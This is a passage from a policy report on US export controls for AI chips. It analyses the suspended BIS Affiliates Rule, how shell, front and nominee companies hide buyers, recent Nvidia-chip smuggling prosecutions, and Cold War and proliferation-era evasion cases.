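The rule nevertheless covers Q. P counts as listed because a listed company owns half of it, and P owns half of Q. OFAC gives the same example in its published answers and also concludes that the second company is blocked. If Q owned half of another company, the rule would cover that one as well, even though multiplying the stakes would give the listed company only 12.5 percent of it.

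The table applies the method to this chain and five other cases. L and M are listed companies, and the others are not.

| Shareholdings | Listed share by multiplication | Share that the rule counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L owns 50% of P; P owns 50% of Q | 25% of Q | 50% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of P; P owns 100% of Q | 49% of Q | 0% | No |
| L owns 35% of P; M owns 15% of P | 50% of P | 50% | Yes |
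| L owns 35% of P; M owns 15% of P; P owns 50% of Q | 25% of Q | 50% | Yes |
| L owns 50% of P and 10% of Q; P owns 40% of Q | 30% of Q | 50% | Yes |
| L owns 25% of P and 25% of Q; P and Q each own 50% of R | 25% of R | 0% | No |

The two cases with a 35 percent and a 15 percent owner come from BIS's example. The others follow from OFAC's definition of indirect ownership, which counts only shares held through companies that are at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons.

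Multiplying the ownership stakes along a chain of companies is a poor way to predict whether the rule applies. A listed company that owns half of a firm that owns half of a business has a 25 percent economic interest in that business and can bring it under the rule, while a listed company with a 49 percent interest might not. This makes some sense if the aim is to find companies that a listed party can influence, since someone who holds half of each company in a chain has a say at every level, but it would make no sense as a measure of who receives the profits.

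The rule also doesn't take control into account. If a listed company owns 49 percent of a business and makes all its decisions, the rule doesn't cover the business. BIS confirmed this in its published answers, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), and OFAC's answers for sanctions are the same. But BIS treats such control, a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that the seller has to investigate before shipping. The EU's sanctions guidance would normally treat the same business as controlled by the listed company.

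A company over the threshold is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a listed military end user and 10 percent by a company on the Entity List. The 10 percent owner's broader restrictions would apply to the whole company. If that owner were a Huawei company, the special product rule for Huawei could also apply, so that some goods made outside the United States would need an American licence. BIS went further here than the OFAC rule it copied, because OFAC generally adds together only stakes under the same type of sanctions.

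### When the seller cannot find the percentage

The Affiliates Rule added red flag 29 to the list BIS publishes for exporters. It applies when a seller has knowledge that an owner of its customer is listed, or is itself restricted because of who owns it. The seller must then find out how much those owners hold. If it can't, it needs whatever licence it would need to sell to the listed owner directly, unless a licence exception applies.

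A seller may know that a listed company is a shareholder in a Thai data-centre business, but not whether it holds 10 percent or 60 percent. The seller must then apply for a licence as if the customer were listed. The application has to name the listed owner, describe the steps the seller took to find the percentage and explain why they failed. If BIS establishes that the stake is under half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required. If the seller ships without applying and the customer turns out to be over the threshold, BIS may decide that the seller had knowledge of the violation, according to the answers reproduced in the National Law Review.

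Red Flag 29 is useful when a customer has a visible listed shareholder but an unclear share register. It helps much less when a listed owner is completely hidden, because the seller has no name to start from. The seller is still liable in that case, because Entity List restrictions carry strict liability. A company can therefore break them without knowing it, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty. BIS says sellers have "an affirmative responsibility to know the ownership" of the foreign companies they deal with.

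### The suspension and China's side of the deal

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS softened it from the start with a temporary licence for sales to affiliates in certain allied countries, and to joint ventures with American or allied companies in most of the world. In October, China greatly expanded its own controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The new controls included a 50 percent rule for subsidiaries of companies on Chinese lists.

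On 30 October, after trade negotiations with China, the US government announced a one-year pause of the rule, which BIS formalized on 10 November. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that China agreed in return to suspend its new rare-earth controls for the same period. They add that the pause applies to affiliates of listed companies from every country. Subsidiaries of listed Russian companies therefore also benefited from the deal with China.

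Under the Federal Register text, the rule would have automatically taken effect again on 10 November 2026. BIS prevented this with a second suspension, filed on 5 November, which lasts until 10 January 2027. The agency had still not considered the public comments it received on the original rule. As of early December, it had announced no further change.

China extended its own suspensions under the deal on 9 November. Its suspension of controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology now runs to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China is also keeping its export ban on 16 American entities suspended for two months from 10 November. Trade and investment bans on 11 American entities remain suspended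 for the same period, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with any of these entities. Separately, China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

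### The argument for the rule and its weak points

The argument for the Affiliates Rule starts from the claim that listed companies can get restricted goods through subsidiaries, which is hard to dispute. Haucore received advanced equipment while its parent was on the list, and nothing in the old standard stopped other groups from doing the same. There is less public evidence about how often subsidiaries pass goods to their parents, and a subsidiary that uses a machine itself has not diverted it. But a parent may not care which company in its group holds the machine.

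A second premise is that BIS can't keep up with new subsidiaries by listing them individually. Adding a name takes a majority vote of a committee drawn from several government departments, followed by a published rule, while registering a company is routine paperwork. BIS says it frequently had to publish additional rules to deal with affiliates, and that it expected listed companies to keep creating new ones. An automatic rule covers a new subsidiary from the day it exists.

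The argument also depends on half-ownership being a good sign of risk. A parent with 80 percent of the shares can usually control a subsidiary, but at exactly 50 percent the other shareholders may be able to block the parent's decisions. A company three levels down may also have little contact with the listed party at the top. The rule will therefore restrict some harmless companies. BIS can exclude them case by case on request, and it expected about 35 requests a year.

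The 50 percent rule depends heavily on whether sellers can find out who owns their customers at a reasonable cost. BIS argues that they already do this for OFAC's rule and can buy the data from commercial vendors. That argument is fair for American banks and large exporters but weaker for foreign distributors, because OFAC's prohibitions mainly bind Americans and transactions in the United States, while the EAR also apply to the goods abroad. The Entity List also contains many companies that OFAC has not blocked, so a seller can't simply reuse its OFAC screening results.

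BIS estimated that the rule would produce 245 extra licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, or about 120 hours in total. That estimate leaves out most of the work, which is checking the owners of every customer whose orders turn out not to need a licence. Exporters could previously rely on a government database of restricted names, but under the rule that database would no longer be complete.

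BIS concedes that ownership data is limited in some places, especially where the listed company is privately held. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) that companies that can't determine a foreign party's ownership "may be unable to proceed". This burdens honest trade in most goods, but it seems acceptable for a few thousand AI chips, because the sale is large enough to pay for a proper investigation and a buyer who won't reveal its owners is a bad candidate for the chips anyway.

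A listed company can also free its affiliates from the rule by selling just enough shares to bring its stake below 50 percent. If it owns exactly half of a holding company that owns ten subsidiaries outright, selling one percentage point frees the holding company and all ten subsidiaries. The listed company may keep almost all of its influence over them. If the buyer secretly holds the shares for the seller, the sale changes nothing in substance, but someone has to discover the arrangement.

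BIS can partly address this through the red flag for minority stakes and by listing particular companies below the threshold by name. It also invited comments on whether to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would make the rule harder to avoid, since a listed investor would have to give up much more ownership to reach 24 percent than 49. But it would also restrict more companies in which the listed investor has no real power, and exporters could no longer use the same threshold for BIS and OFAC.

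So far, trade retaliation has been the decisive objection to the rule. Covering subsidiaries of every listed company affects much ordinary commerce, and China can respond by withholding materials that American manufacturers need. Narrower controls may carry less risk. The November 2026 rule on remote access came out during the truce, just as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi in China (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to*, 2026). Eight days later, China extended its pause on the gallium ban. This is only one episode, but it suggests that the United States can tighten controls on AI chips without losing the wider deal.

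### What the rule would add for AI chips

The headquarters test already requires a licence in the most obvious case, a listed Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. The Biren subsidiaries are in China, so sales to them already require one too. The Affiliates Rule would not create a new licence requirement for selling the most powerful chips to these buyers.

The Affiliates Rule's main addition would be strict liability. The headquarters test applies when the seller knows that the buyer has a Chinese headquarters or parent, or is aware that this is highly probable. Suppose a listed Chinese company secretly owns 60 percent of a cloud company in a country where chips need no licence. A seller who was genuinely deceived about the ownership would not break the headquarters test, but under the Affiliates Rule it would have made an unlicensed sale to a restricted party. Sellers would therefore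 have a stronger reason to investigate before selling. How much stronger depends on whether BIS, which is reportedly reluctant to fine such sellers, becomes willing to do so.

The rule would also help when ownership is divided. If two listed Chinese companies each own 25 percent of a data-centre company run from Kuala Lumpur, and Malaysians own the rest, the company may have no Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule adds the two stakes together, so it covers the company.

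For some weaker chips, the Affiliates Rule would change how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an application. BIS now considers Chinese applications for the H200 case by case, but listed parties generally face a presumption of denial, as BIS (2025) explained when it announced the rule. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed AI company can now apply for H200s under case-by-case review, but if the rule returned, the subsidiary would normally face the same terms as its parent. The difference may be smaller in practice because officials can already consider the parent when they review an application.

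Many listings cover every item subject to the EAR, so the rule would also apply to goods below the chip thresholds, such as networking equipment and less powerful processors. It would extend the special product rule for Huawei to companies that Huawei owns at least half of, which could matter if one of them ordered chips from a foreign factory.

The rule has no effect on a Chinese company that BIS has not listed, or on that company's subsidiaries. It also does little about rented computing, because the customer is not normally a party to the chip sale. Its restrictions extend from a listed company to the businesses it owns, but not to its owners or their other companies. Suppose BIS lists a Malaysian trading company for smuggling servers. Its owner can register a second company in his own name and start ordering again. The listed company owns no part of the new one, so the Affiliates Rule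 doesn't apply unless BIS lists the owner as well.

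## Why shell and front companies are hard to police

Smugglers can replace a listed company. The companies that hide a Chinese customer also differ a good deal, so a check that exposes one will often miss another.

### What each kind of company hides

A shell company has little or no business of its own. Most are lawful, and people use them to hold a building, a patent or a stake in a joint venture. A shell can pass a document check because its registration number, address and director's signature may all be genuine. A visit to the address or a request for past accounts is more likely to expose it, since it may have no staff, premises or earlier customers.

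A front company does business on behalf of a hidden party. Some fronts are shells, but others are active businesses with a real owner. For example, a Texan might own a computer business outright and order servers with money from a company in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen company is his customer and financier but not a shareholder, so it doesn't appear in the share register.

An ordinary subsidiary doesn't usually hide its owner. It defeats only the crudest check, comparing the customer's name with the Entity List. Looking up the parent company solves the problem, so ownership rules work best against ordinary subsidiaries.

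Resellers are hard to judge by their orders because they don't buy for their own use. The seller has to ask about the next buyer, and even an honest reseller may refuse to answer for fear that the seller will go to that buyer directly.

A nominee is an individual who holds shares or a directorship in their own name for somebody else. Nominees defeat an ownership search because it ends at a human being, as FATF's standard requires, but not the one who owns or controls the company. The agreement that names that person may be in a lawyer's files.

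In public filings, a nominee arrangement can look exactly like a real transfer. In September 2020 BIS listed the British businessman Graham Avery and his company PremiAir Aerospace over an alleged scheme to get helicopters for an Iranian military buyer. Avery denied any knowledge of the scheme. Kharon traced several of his other companies to new owners, including a woman whom social media posts identify as his daughter. On 1 October 2025, two days after the Affiliates Rule came out, he transferred one of these companies to her and a close associate in equal shares. Avery may simply have been giving his family some property, but the filings would look the same if he had kept control.

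The categories also overlap. A shell with a nominee shareholder can act as a front, and it would then pass both the document check and the ownership check.

### The race between forming a company and listing it

Registering a company is much faster than adding one to an export-control list. In most American states, anyone can register a company online for no more than a few hundred dollars, and nobody at the registry asks what the company intends to buy.

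BIS listed Beijing E-Science in July 2021 for supplying restricted technology to parties under US sanctions. Seven days later its chairman, Minxian Kong, set up Microblox Technology, a similar business at the same Beijing address. BIS had not listed Kong, who owns all of Microblox, so the Affiliates Rule would not cover the company even if the rule were in force. In August 2024 a German firm announced a distribution agreement with Microblox. Kharon suggests that Microblox could pass restricted goods to listed companies, but doesn't report that it has.

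An invented example gives a sense of how the race usually goes. Suppose officials take ten months to notice a smuggler's company and five more to list it, and the smuggler takes one month to replace it. Each company trades for 15 months out of every 16, so the smuggler is in business for

15 ÷ (15 + 1) ≈ 94 percent of the time.

If officials worked twice as fast, the company would last seven and a half months, and the smuggler would still be in business 88 percent of the time. If officials worked no faster but a new company needed six months to place its first order, because sellers wanted to see a trading history and visit the premises, the smuggler would be in business for 15 months out of 21, or 71 percent of the time. With both changes, the share would fall to 56 percent.

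In this example, slowing the replacement achieves more than speeding up the listing. The example understates the officials' difficulty in one respect, since a smuggler who has already registered a second company loses no time. Hong Kong suppliers to Russia have benefited from the same imbalance. Criminal charges, unlike listings, target people, and a smuggler in custody can't easily start again.

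### How easily agents sell untraceable companies

Many people pay an agent to form a company for them. International standards require the agent to identify the client, and the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents do. Their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports the full results.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company anonymously. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries, randomly varying the supposed client and the wording. Some clients came from small, rich countries with a clean reputation. Others came from countries known for corruption and worked in government procurement, and a third group had profiles meant to suggest terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

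An agent complied fully by asking for a certified copy of an identity document. Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent who asked for no identity document at all. If each reply is an independent draw, a client who gets ten replies has a good chance of finding at least one agent in the second group:

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

A client's odds may be even better in practice, because the client can choose a lax country. Contrary to expectation, agents in tax havens complied more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and American agents were among the least likely to ask who the client was. Telling agents about the rules made no difference, and offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for documents. Agents replied less often to the terrorism profiles but mostly did not react to signs of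 corruption.

The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some agents might have asked for a passport before taking payment. A bank might also have asked for one later, and a company without a bank account can't buy many servers. The results are also more than a decade old, and several countries have changed their laws since.

Sharman had got similar results in a smaller 2010 study, in which 17 of 45 agents offered him a company without proof of identity. *Banking Bad?*, a later global experiment by the same three researchers, is the nearest thing to a replication. It tested banks as well as agents and again found that they paid little attention to how risky the customer looked. All of this work comes from one team, though the design is simple enough for others to repeat.

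The experiment measured how easily someone can hide behind a company, but a chip smuggler may not need to hide. If the Texan in the earlier example sends his agent a certified passport, the agent has followed every rule, yet the customer behind the Texan remains hidden.

### Where the trail breaks

Each country keeps its own company records, so a Californian seller with a Thai customer depends on what the Thai registry collects and publishes. American investigators who want the customer's bank records normally have to ask the Thai authorities. If a company in another country owns the Thai one, the investigators have to start again there. Governments created registers of beneficial owners partly to shorten this search.

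Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreigners with honest businesses pay a local resident to serve. Hiring a director is therefore not suspicious in itself. Questioning the director named in the records may reveal little if that person serves on dozens of boards and signs whatever the agent sends.

Each firm in the supply chain also sees only its own step. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes an example from the complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Prosecutors allege that straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for someone else, obtained Nvidia chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. At American warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced the Nvidia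 labels with the name of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers then described the goods as generic computer parts. If this is right, the seller saw only an ordinary sale, and the carrier saw only ordinary parts.

The country where the goods are may also have little reason to stop them. Malaysia had no permit requirement of its own for American AI chips until 2025. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), an alleged co-conspirator in the case of Earthmade Computer, a Californian reseller, emailed a Malaysian government official in March 2024 to say that 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China. American prosecutors did not obtain an indictment until two and a half years later.

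Some governments do bring charges. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 Nvidia B300 servers had entered China.

### What an ownership check would have found

American prosecutors brought several chip-smuggling cases between November 2025 and October 2026. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged and about $974 million in chips and servers. That total combines completed exports, attempted exports and payments, and more than half of it comes from the Super Micro case. The table covers the other cases, and its contents are allegations except where someone has pleaded guilty.

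| Company | Owner of record | False statement | Value | Status | Would an ownership check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li | Where the chips were going | 400 A100s exported; $3.89 million wired from China | Four people charged in November 2025; one guilty plea reported in December 2026 | No |
| Hao Global, near Houston | Alan Hao Hsu | What the goods were and who would receive them | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 | No |
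| A New York technology company | Fanyue Gong | That the customers needed no licence | Not given separately | Gong arrested in December 2025 | No, if the seller checked only the straw purchasers |
| A Virginia IT services company | A large Beijing IT company | Plans to mislead officials about the customer | Not given separately | Its chief executive, Benlin Yuan, arrested in November 2025 | It would have found the Chinese parent |
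| Two companies in Thailand | Not disclosed | That the Thai companies were the real buyers | One order of $170 million, not completed | Three people charged in March 2026 | Unclear |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Greg Lui | Who would use the servers, and where | More than $300 million | Lui arrested in October 2026 | No |

Janford Realtor is the clearest example of a front. Ho, an American citizen, and Li, a Chinese citizen living in California, owned and controlled it, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An ownership search would have found the two men whom prosecutors accuse of running the scheme. Li's nationality might have prompted more questions, but the headquarters test doesn't depend on an owner's nationality, and the company was in Florida.

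According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors allege that the group first found people in China who wanted Nvidia chips and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Janford had never handled a property deal, and that the US attorney in Tampa, Gregory Kehoe, asked why a realty company was sending AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand.

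Janford's alleged supplier, Brian Raymond, was unlikely to ask that question. He is also a defendant, and supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. The firms that sold to Raymond could have asked, but they saw an electronics company buying electronics. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a Tampa man had pleaded guilty to export violations.

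Hao Global comes close to the invented Texan. Its founder, Hsu, is a naturalised American citizen, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone else secretly owned the company. The US attorney in Houston called it a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". A seller who asked for accounts would have had reason to wonder how such a company could pay for $160 million of chips. It was funded by more than $50 million in wires from China, which its bank was better placed to see than its suppliers were.

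The Virginia company is the only one in the table with a known Chinese parent. An ownership check would have found that parent at once, but a chip seller that checks only its buyers may never have had a reason to run one on this company. The Justice Department does not describe the company as the buyer of the mislabelled chips. It alleges that Yuan recruited people to inspect the chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the goods were bound for China.

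Earthmade is harder to recognise as a front because it appears to have been a working business. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that its website offers a wide range of Supermicro servers, and it seems to resell several Nvidia products. A large order from such a company would have looked less odd than one from an estate agent. Prosecutors say Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024 and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

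Lui was the owner of record, and the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) does not mention a hidden owner. An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. If that is true, the hidden party was a customer, which no share register would have listed.

Payments are a better clue. IANS reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies don't normally buy the servers they move, so anyone who saw the transfers should have asked whose money it was.

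In an earlier case, prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over ALX Solutions, which had sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The forwarders never paid for the shipments. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). A chip maker doesn't see the payments its customer receives, and although investigators can get the payment records, they usually do so after the goods have gone.

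These cases are not a fair sample of chip smuggling. Prosecutors can most easily charge people who live in the United States and are named in the paperwork, so schemes with well-hidden owners are probably under-represented. Ownership checks may also have stopped some deals before they became cases. Still, the prosecutions show that large schemes can work without hiding who owns the buyer.

These cases also make a US address less reassuring. Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were all in the United States, and the November 2026 rule favours companies headquartered there. The rule would still have required Earthmade to disclose an independent Malaysian buyer to BIS before shipping. It would have done less to stop Hao Global, whose papers misdescribed the goods.

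The Thai orders are the only case in the table where companies' own checks seem to have worked. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware maker in October 2023 for about $170 million. Six hundred of the servers contained controlled chips. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them.

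That month he asked the hardware maker to add two associates to an email thread about the compliance review. The hardware maker noticed that the company of one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, was in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

The companies did not need to trace shareholders to check who was taking part in the deal and whether the supposed user could be found, and the order was large enough to justify the effort. But the alleged conspirators lost only that one sale. In April 2024 English went back to the same hardware maker for another 500 servers, with a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user. That order also failed, and prosecutors did not charge him until almost two years later.

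## What earlier evasion cases showed

Since the 1970s, buyers in the Soviet bloc, Libya, Iran and Russia have used intermediaries to get goods that Western governments would not sell them. Most of the charges in the chip prosecutions are still unproved, but courts and official inquiries finished many of the older cases long ago, so much more is known about who was behind the intermediaries and how they were discovered.

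### Computers for the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Soviet industry wanted Western computers and the machines that make and test chips. According to The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union*, the KGB set up a network of front companies in the 1970s, when better relations had loosened the embargo. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that by 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, was warning of front organisations that were hard to trace.

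Werner Bruchhausen, a West German engineer, ran several companies in Southern California from a mansion outside Munich, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Prosecutors said he sold the Soviet bloc more than $6 million of American equipment. To manufacturers, his companies looked like Californian customers, and sales within the United States needed no export licence. The false statements to the government came later, when the goods left the country. In June 1981, German and American customs agents learned that some microwave receivers supposedly bought by the Yugoslav defence ministry had gone straight to a Soviet trading organisation in Moscow, according to Senate hearing pages copied in *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*.

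Anonymous letters had reportedly warned American officials about the companies years before. A grand jury indicted Bruchhausen in August 1981, but the British police did not arrest him until May 1985. A Senate subcommittee used the case in its hearings on *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982). The government also tightened its controls. The Customs Service began a programme to inspect outgoing cargo in 1981, and in 1985 Congress made it a crime to possess goods with intent to export them illegally.

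In 1992 a federal appeals court reversed Bruchhausen's conviction for wire fraud, although Judge Canby accepted that Bruchhausen had deceived manufacturers and the government for more than ten years. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the court held that their interest in where their products ended up was not "property" that the wire fraud law protects. The Supreme Court probably weakened that reasoning in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who had lied to win public work, even though the government had not proved that the customer lost money. A front that lies to a chip seller may therefore be guilty of fraud as well as an export offence.

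An ownership check on one of the Californian companies might have found Bruchhausen, but his name would have meant little to a manufacturer before 1981. The name would have helped investigators more, by connecting several apparently separate American buyers.

Richard Mueller, another West German, is a better case for ownership checks. The US government put him on its list of forbidden customers in 1981. Time reported that over the next two years he bought two VAX 11-780 minicomputers from the German subsidiary of Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, through a firm he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time. Digital's subsidiary needed to know only that a man on the list controlled its customer. An ownership check would have stopped the sale if the firm's records named him, but probably not if he had used a nominee.

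Mueller also bought through South Africa. In November 1983, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), police and customs officers in the Swedish port of Helsingborg were watching four crates that they thought held Digital computers bound for the Soviet Union. The computers had apparently been delivered to South Africa first. West German customs had stopped another part of the shipment in Hamburg. The seizures exposed the route, but American officials never proved where the two earlier VAXes had gone.

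US export orders can now cover people and companies related to an offender by ownership, control or business ties. Officials can therefore name a firm like Deutsche Integrated Time along with its owner, but only if they know the firm exists.

Sellers risked little by exporting carelessly, or even by knowingly breaking the rules. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes Information Magnetics, a genuine Californian manufacturer that in 1974 exported more than $800,000 worth of data-processing equipment to Poland and other embargoed countries. The authorities acted only after they had 55 counts against it. Its president pleaded guilty, paid a $10,000 fine and lost his export rights for five years.

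### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s, the Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines, which depend partly on precisely shaped propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut such propellers, and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the computers that controlled them. Two Japanese trading companies, C. Itoh and Wako Koeki, arranged the deal.

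Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg lied about the equipment they were selling, but they had no need to hide the buyer, which was openly a Soviet trading organisation. CoCom rules barred sales of machines that could cut along more than two axes at once, and Toshiba Machine's had nine. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model that needed no special approval, and Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a similar story about the controllers.

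In December 1985, Kazuo Kumagai, a former Wako Koeki employee who had worked in Moscow, wrote to CoCom about the sale. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted the company's denial. The case revived only when the United States pressed both governments and the Norwegian police investigated Kongsberg. A Tokyo court eventually convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. The Los Angeles Times' *PROJECT X* called the case the most damaging of recent years. That description may overstate the harm, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

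Japan increased its penalties and hired more inspectors. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and barred their parent companies from American government contracts, both for three years. Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of Toshiba Machine and said it had known nothing about the sale. Congress therefore penalized parent companies for what their subsidiaries did, whereas the suspended Affiliates Rule only extends restrictions from listed companies to the businesses they own. Penalizing parents gave them a reason to supervise their subsidiaries' exports, though it also punished many Toshiba employees who had nothing to do with the sale.

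An engineer who inspected the machine could have seen that the export papers were false, but ownership data would not have helped. The same is true of servers described as generic computer parts when they leave an American warehouse.

### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold the technology abroad. Around 2000, Libya wanted thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. No single supplier could openly sell them, so Khan's associates ordered the parts from companies in several countries and collected them in Dubai.

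His main associate there was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whose family ran SMB Computers, a working business that also served as a front. Tahir got many of the metal parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which belonged to a Malaysian oil-services group. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, SCOPE made 14 types of component under a 13 million ringgit contract (then about $3.4 million) and shipped them to Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company. SCOPE said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police did not find that it knew about Libya.

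American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for years. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to be diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Some of the boxes still had SCOPE's name on them. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over documents and equipment, which gave investigators much more evidence about the suppliers.

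Until then, most export-control law had concerned the countries that made sensitive goods. In response to Khan, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, which requires every country to control exports, transit and brokering of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007. Malaysia passed its own in 2010, six years after the resolution, and used it in 2025 to introduce permits for American AI chips.

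An ownership search would have traced SCOPE to respectable Malaysian shareholders and SMB Computers to Tahir's family, but it would not have linked either company to Libya. A supplier who asked why an oil company needed thousands of thin-walled parts with such fine tolerances might have learned more. But the network had divided the work so that most suppliers saw only a few components.

### Mayrow and the order that named a network

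In June 2006 BIS issued an order against Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, and a group of related companies and people. BIS said they had acquired electronic components that could be used in roadside bombs, and that such parts had been used against coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The order required a licence for anything subject to the EAR that went to a named party. BIS did not say how it had discovered the network.

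In September 2008, American prosecutors charged eight people and eight companies, alleging that trading companies in Dubai and Malaysia had bought parts from American suppliers and forwarded them to Iran. The trading companies allegedly told the suppliers that the goods would stay where they were delivered. Most of the goods were cheap and ordinary. They included 12,000 microcontrollers, the small chips that run household appliances, and more than 5,000 other integrated circuits.

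BIS had to amend the order within three months to add more names, which showed the weakness of naming companies one by one. But the order also led to a lasting change in the law. The Entity List had mainly covered parties involved in weapons of mass destruction, so roadside bombs did not fit. In August 2008 BIS widened the grounds for listing to include any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The next month it moved the Mayrow parties onto the list and added 75 more. BIS could not have listed AI companies like Biren and Zhipu so easily under the old grounds.

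Ownership data would have helped a seller here only if one of the Dubai companies had an owner who was already under restrictions. Most of the companies had probably never come to anyone's attention before. But once BIS had identified Mayrow, common owners and addresses were a good way to find its other companies. A supplier that had sold a few hundred dollars' worth of microcontrollers could hardly have done that research itself.

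### ZTE's plan for intermediaries

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, sold phone networks to Iran. It made much of the equipment itself but also needed American servers and software, which it could not lawfully send there.

BIS later published two internal ZTE documents, one of them from 2011, that discuss this problem openly. They describe a "cut-off company" that would sign contracts involving controlled goods to keep ZTE's name off them. They also note that the extra company made each deal slower and more expensive. One document describes a similar method used by a rival it calls F7, which many readers took to be Huawei. The documents are unusual because ZTE wrote down the intermediary's purpose, which outsiders normally have to infer from its behaviour.

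The first public evidence came from Reuters in March 2012. Its reporters had obtained a 907-page packing list for a delivery to Iran's main telecommunications company, and the list included products from several American firms. ZTE paused its sales to Iran, then resumed them through another company. It also formed a team of employees to remove evidence of the sales from its files, so even the lawyers it had hired for the investigation gave American officials false information.

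In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to export, obstruction and false-statement charges and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. BIS also suspended an order that would have cut ZTE off from American goods. It activated the order in April 2018 because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and ZTE had to stop most of its business. ZTE got the order lifted that July by paying another $1 billion, replacing its board and accepting American compliance monitors.

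ZTE wanted an intermediary that nobody would connect with it, so a share register would have helped only if ZTE had failed to hide the connection. BIS added one alleged intermediary, Beijing 8-Star, to the Entity List, but it got the name from ZTE's documents. Someone who knew only the intermediary's name would have had to ask why it wanted equipment for an Iranian phone network.

### Skycom, sold on paper

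Huawei also served customers in Iran through Skycom, a Hong Kong company that operated mainly in Iran. In 2010 Skycom offered to sell Iran's largest mobile operator at least €1.3 million of embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment, according to Reuters reporting described by The Jerusalem Post.

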